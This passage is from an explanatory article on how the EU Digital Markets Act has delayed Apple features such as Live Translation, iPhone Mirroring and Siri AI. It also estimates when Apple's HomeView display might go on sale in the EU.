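Changing the law would take even longer. The DMA required the Commission to review it by 3 May 2026 and requires another review every three years. The Commission says it would consult before making any changes, which the European Parliament and the member states would then have to approve. An amendment in Apple's favour would probably come too late to help anyone who wants a HomeView in 2027.

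### How did Apple's earlier delays end?

Apple has withheld some features from EU iPhones since 2024, though two of them have now arrived. Most of the table below comes from *These Apple Features Aren't Available in the EU* (Milan, 2026), an overview on the German site Apfelpatient. "Missing" means missing as of June 2026, when Milan compiled the list.

| Feature | Introduced elsewhere | Apple's reason | Outcome in the EU |
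|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | October 2024 | Regulatory uncertainty | Arrived in spring 2025 with iOS 18.4 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | Extra engineering to comply with the DMA | Arrived in December 2025 with iOS 26.2 |
| iPhone Mirroring | Announced June 2024 | No secure way to open it to other companies' devices | Missing, no date |
| Visited Places and Preferred Routes in Maps | Announced June 2025 | Other apps might get the location data | Missing |
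| Automatic sharing of Wi-Fi networks with the Apple Watch | Already in use | Privacy | Apple removed it in December 2025 |
| Tap to Share, for exchanging details with a shop | Announced June 2026 | None given | Missing, also in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | Announced June 2026 | Risks of giving rival assistants the same access | Missing, no date |

Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods, is the most encouraging case. EU users waited about three months for it. *Apple is delaying its live translation for Europeans* (Chan, 2025) reported Apple's explanation that it needed more time to work out how new features could comply with the rules. By that explanation, Apple didn't reject the idea of complying.

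Apple was also complaining publicly about the law while it did that work. Two days before Chan's report, Apple wrote in *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) that the act was "forcing us to make some concerning changes". Live Translation arrived less than three months later, so the angry statement of June 2026 is weak evidence that Apple won't settle.

The EU launch of Apple Intelligence is a less informative precedent. The Next Web mentions months of negotiations, and Milan mentions a version that complied with the DMA, but neither describes what Apple changed. The features reached EU iPhones in the same update that added German, so language support may have influenced the date as much as the law did. Those first features also didn't include the Siri AI functions that Apple is reluctant to share.

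The missing features have more in common with Siri AI. iPhone Mirroring lets a person operate an entire iPhone from a Mac, and Meta has already used the DMA to ask for access to it, according to an Apple white paper that Milan cites. Visited Places records the restaurants, shops and museums someone has been to. In February the Commission made a decision about Apple Maps that 9to5Mac's *EU Archives* describes as a win for Apple, but Visited Places was still missing in June, probably because the interoperability duty comes from iOS, whatever the status of the Maps app.

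Milan found that nearly all the gaps involve either an exclusive link between Apple devices or the collection of sensitive data. Siri AI draws on sensitive data, and HomeView adds an exclusive link to the iPhone. This pattern suggests that Siri AI is closer to iPhone Mirroring than to Live Translation, so a short wait is unlikely.

There is more reason to expect Siri AI in the EU than iPhone Mirroring. Apple has proposed, but not built, a way to give rivals access to the assistant's functions. The Commission has since let Google screen assistants for access to Android's most sensitive functions. Siri AI is also worth much more to Apple, because it is the main new feature of the iPhone's software, while Mirroring is a convenience for people who also own a Mac. Spider's Web expects Siri AI to reach EU iPhones "sooner or later", and that seems more likely than not. But the wait could be long,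 since iPhone Mirroring has been delayed for more than two years.

Unlike all the other cases, the Wi-Fi case ended with users losing a feature. An iPhone used to share its Wi-Fi networks automatically with its owner's Apple Watch. The Commission ordered Apple to offer the same to other companies' devices, and Apple responded by switching the feature off in the EU in iOS 26.2, the update that delivered Live Translation.

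Apple could treat Siri AI similarly and release a European version that holds conversations but can't search messages or act in apps. Apple would then have no such access to share with rivals. It has not suggested doing this. Such a version would be awkward to advertise and would leave HomeView without its personal features.

### Is HomeView the first device the dispute has kept out?

Taken literally, AppleInsider's claim that Apple's hardware was being affected "for the first time" is wrong. People in the EU who bought AirPods in September 2025 had to wait for Live Translation, and Apple Watch owners there lost automatic Wi-Fi sharing that December.

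Thesis9 makes a narrower claim, that HomeView is the first whole device the dispute has kept out of the EU. This fits Milan's list, which contains only features of devices that Apple sells in Europe. EU law had changed Apple's hardware before, and Spider's Web gives the iPhone's USB-C port as an example. But a different law led to that port, and Apple complied by changing the phone.

The narrower claim is probably right, and it affects how long Europeans might have to wait. Apple could deliver Live Translation overnight as an update to phones and earbuds that people already owned. To launch HomeView, it would also have to set euro prices, supply shops and arrange repairs. But Apple had already been paid for the AirPods, whereas it earns nothing from HomeView until it sells it. That gives Apple a little more reason to settle, though probably not much.

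### Could it happen in spring 2027?

Schwuchow suspects that Apple is aiming to bring Siri AI to the EU with iOS 27.5, but notes that Apple has not confirmed this. The assistant is still in beta, even in English, and Schwuchow expects the finished version in spring 2027. Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones at the same point in the yearly cycle, with iOS 18.4. If Apple keeps to its last schedule, iOS 27.5 would come out in May, as iOS 26.5 did.

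But finishing the beta wouldn't remove the legal obstacle. The duty to share applies to a beta as much as to a finished product, so Apple will face the same demand in May as it did in September. The Next Web had already said in June that this second delay, unlike the first, had no resolution in sight.

The engineering also makes May look early. Apple asked for 18 months to open the iPhone to rival assistants, and Gruber reported that the work could take up to two years. Even if Apple had started on the day it announced HomeView, 18 months would take it to April 2028. A launch in spring 2027 would therefore require one of these things:

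- Apple began the work well before October, without announcing it.
- Apple releases a reduced Siri AI in the EU.
- The Commission lets Siri AI launch before rivals have equal access, which it refused to do in June.

If the Commission opened a specification proceeding for Siri AI in January 2027, it would have to decide by July. If it gave Apple the same terms as Google, rivals would get access to the iPhone in the second half of 2028.

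Siri AI might arrive sooner, perhaps with the iPhone software of autumn 2027, if the Commission let Apple launch it while the work was under way. Google got that treatment for Gemini, but Gemini was already on Android phones. The Commission might be less lenient with a product that Apple hasn't launched yet.

### What has to happen before HomeView goes on sale?

Apple first needs a design for sharing Siri AI's functions that it is willing to build. The DMA has no system of approval before a launch, so Apple could release Siri AI without the Commission's permission, using its own design for giving rivals access, and defend that design afterwards. However, Apple wants approval before it starts building.

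An agreement that covered only rival assistants on the phone might not be enough to bring HomeView to the EU. Apple would probably also want to know whether it had to let rival displays connect to the iPhone the way HomeView does.

Next, Apple would have to release Siri AI on EU iPhones. Developers in the EU can't yet test the assistant on a phone, so they would need time to adapt their apps.

Language may also delay HomeView in some countries. Spider's Web doubts that Poland would get it even after a settlement, because Apple's AI doesn't support Polish, though the article notes that Poles can already use Apple Intelligence in other languages. Apple could sell HomeView in Poland without Polish support, but it has shown no sign of wanting to sell an English-only display in countries where few people speak English at home.

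Switzerland, which is outside the EU, will be a useful test. It got iPhone Mirroring and Visited Places from the start, as Milan points out, but Apple doesn't sell HomeView there either. If Apple starts selling the display in Switzerland with support for German but still doesn't sell it in Germany, the DMA dispute will be the main remaining obstacle in Germany.

According to Thesis9, a settlement over Siri AI would "very likely" bring HomeView to the EU as well. That is reasonable because a settlement would remove Apple's stated reason for withholding the display, but Apple has not promised to release it there once Siri AI launches. Apple began selling HomeView in the first seven countries only a month after announcing it. Ireland could follow quickly because Siri AI already works in English, and buyers there might get HomeView within a few months of Siri AI reaching their iPhones. Buyers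 in Poland could have to wait until Siri AI supports Polish.
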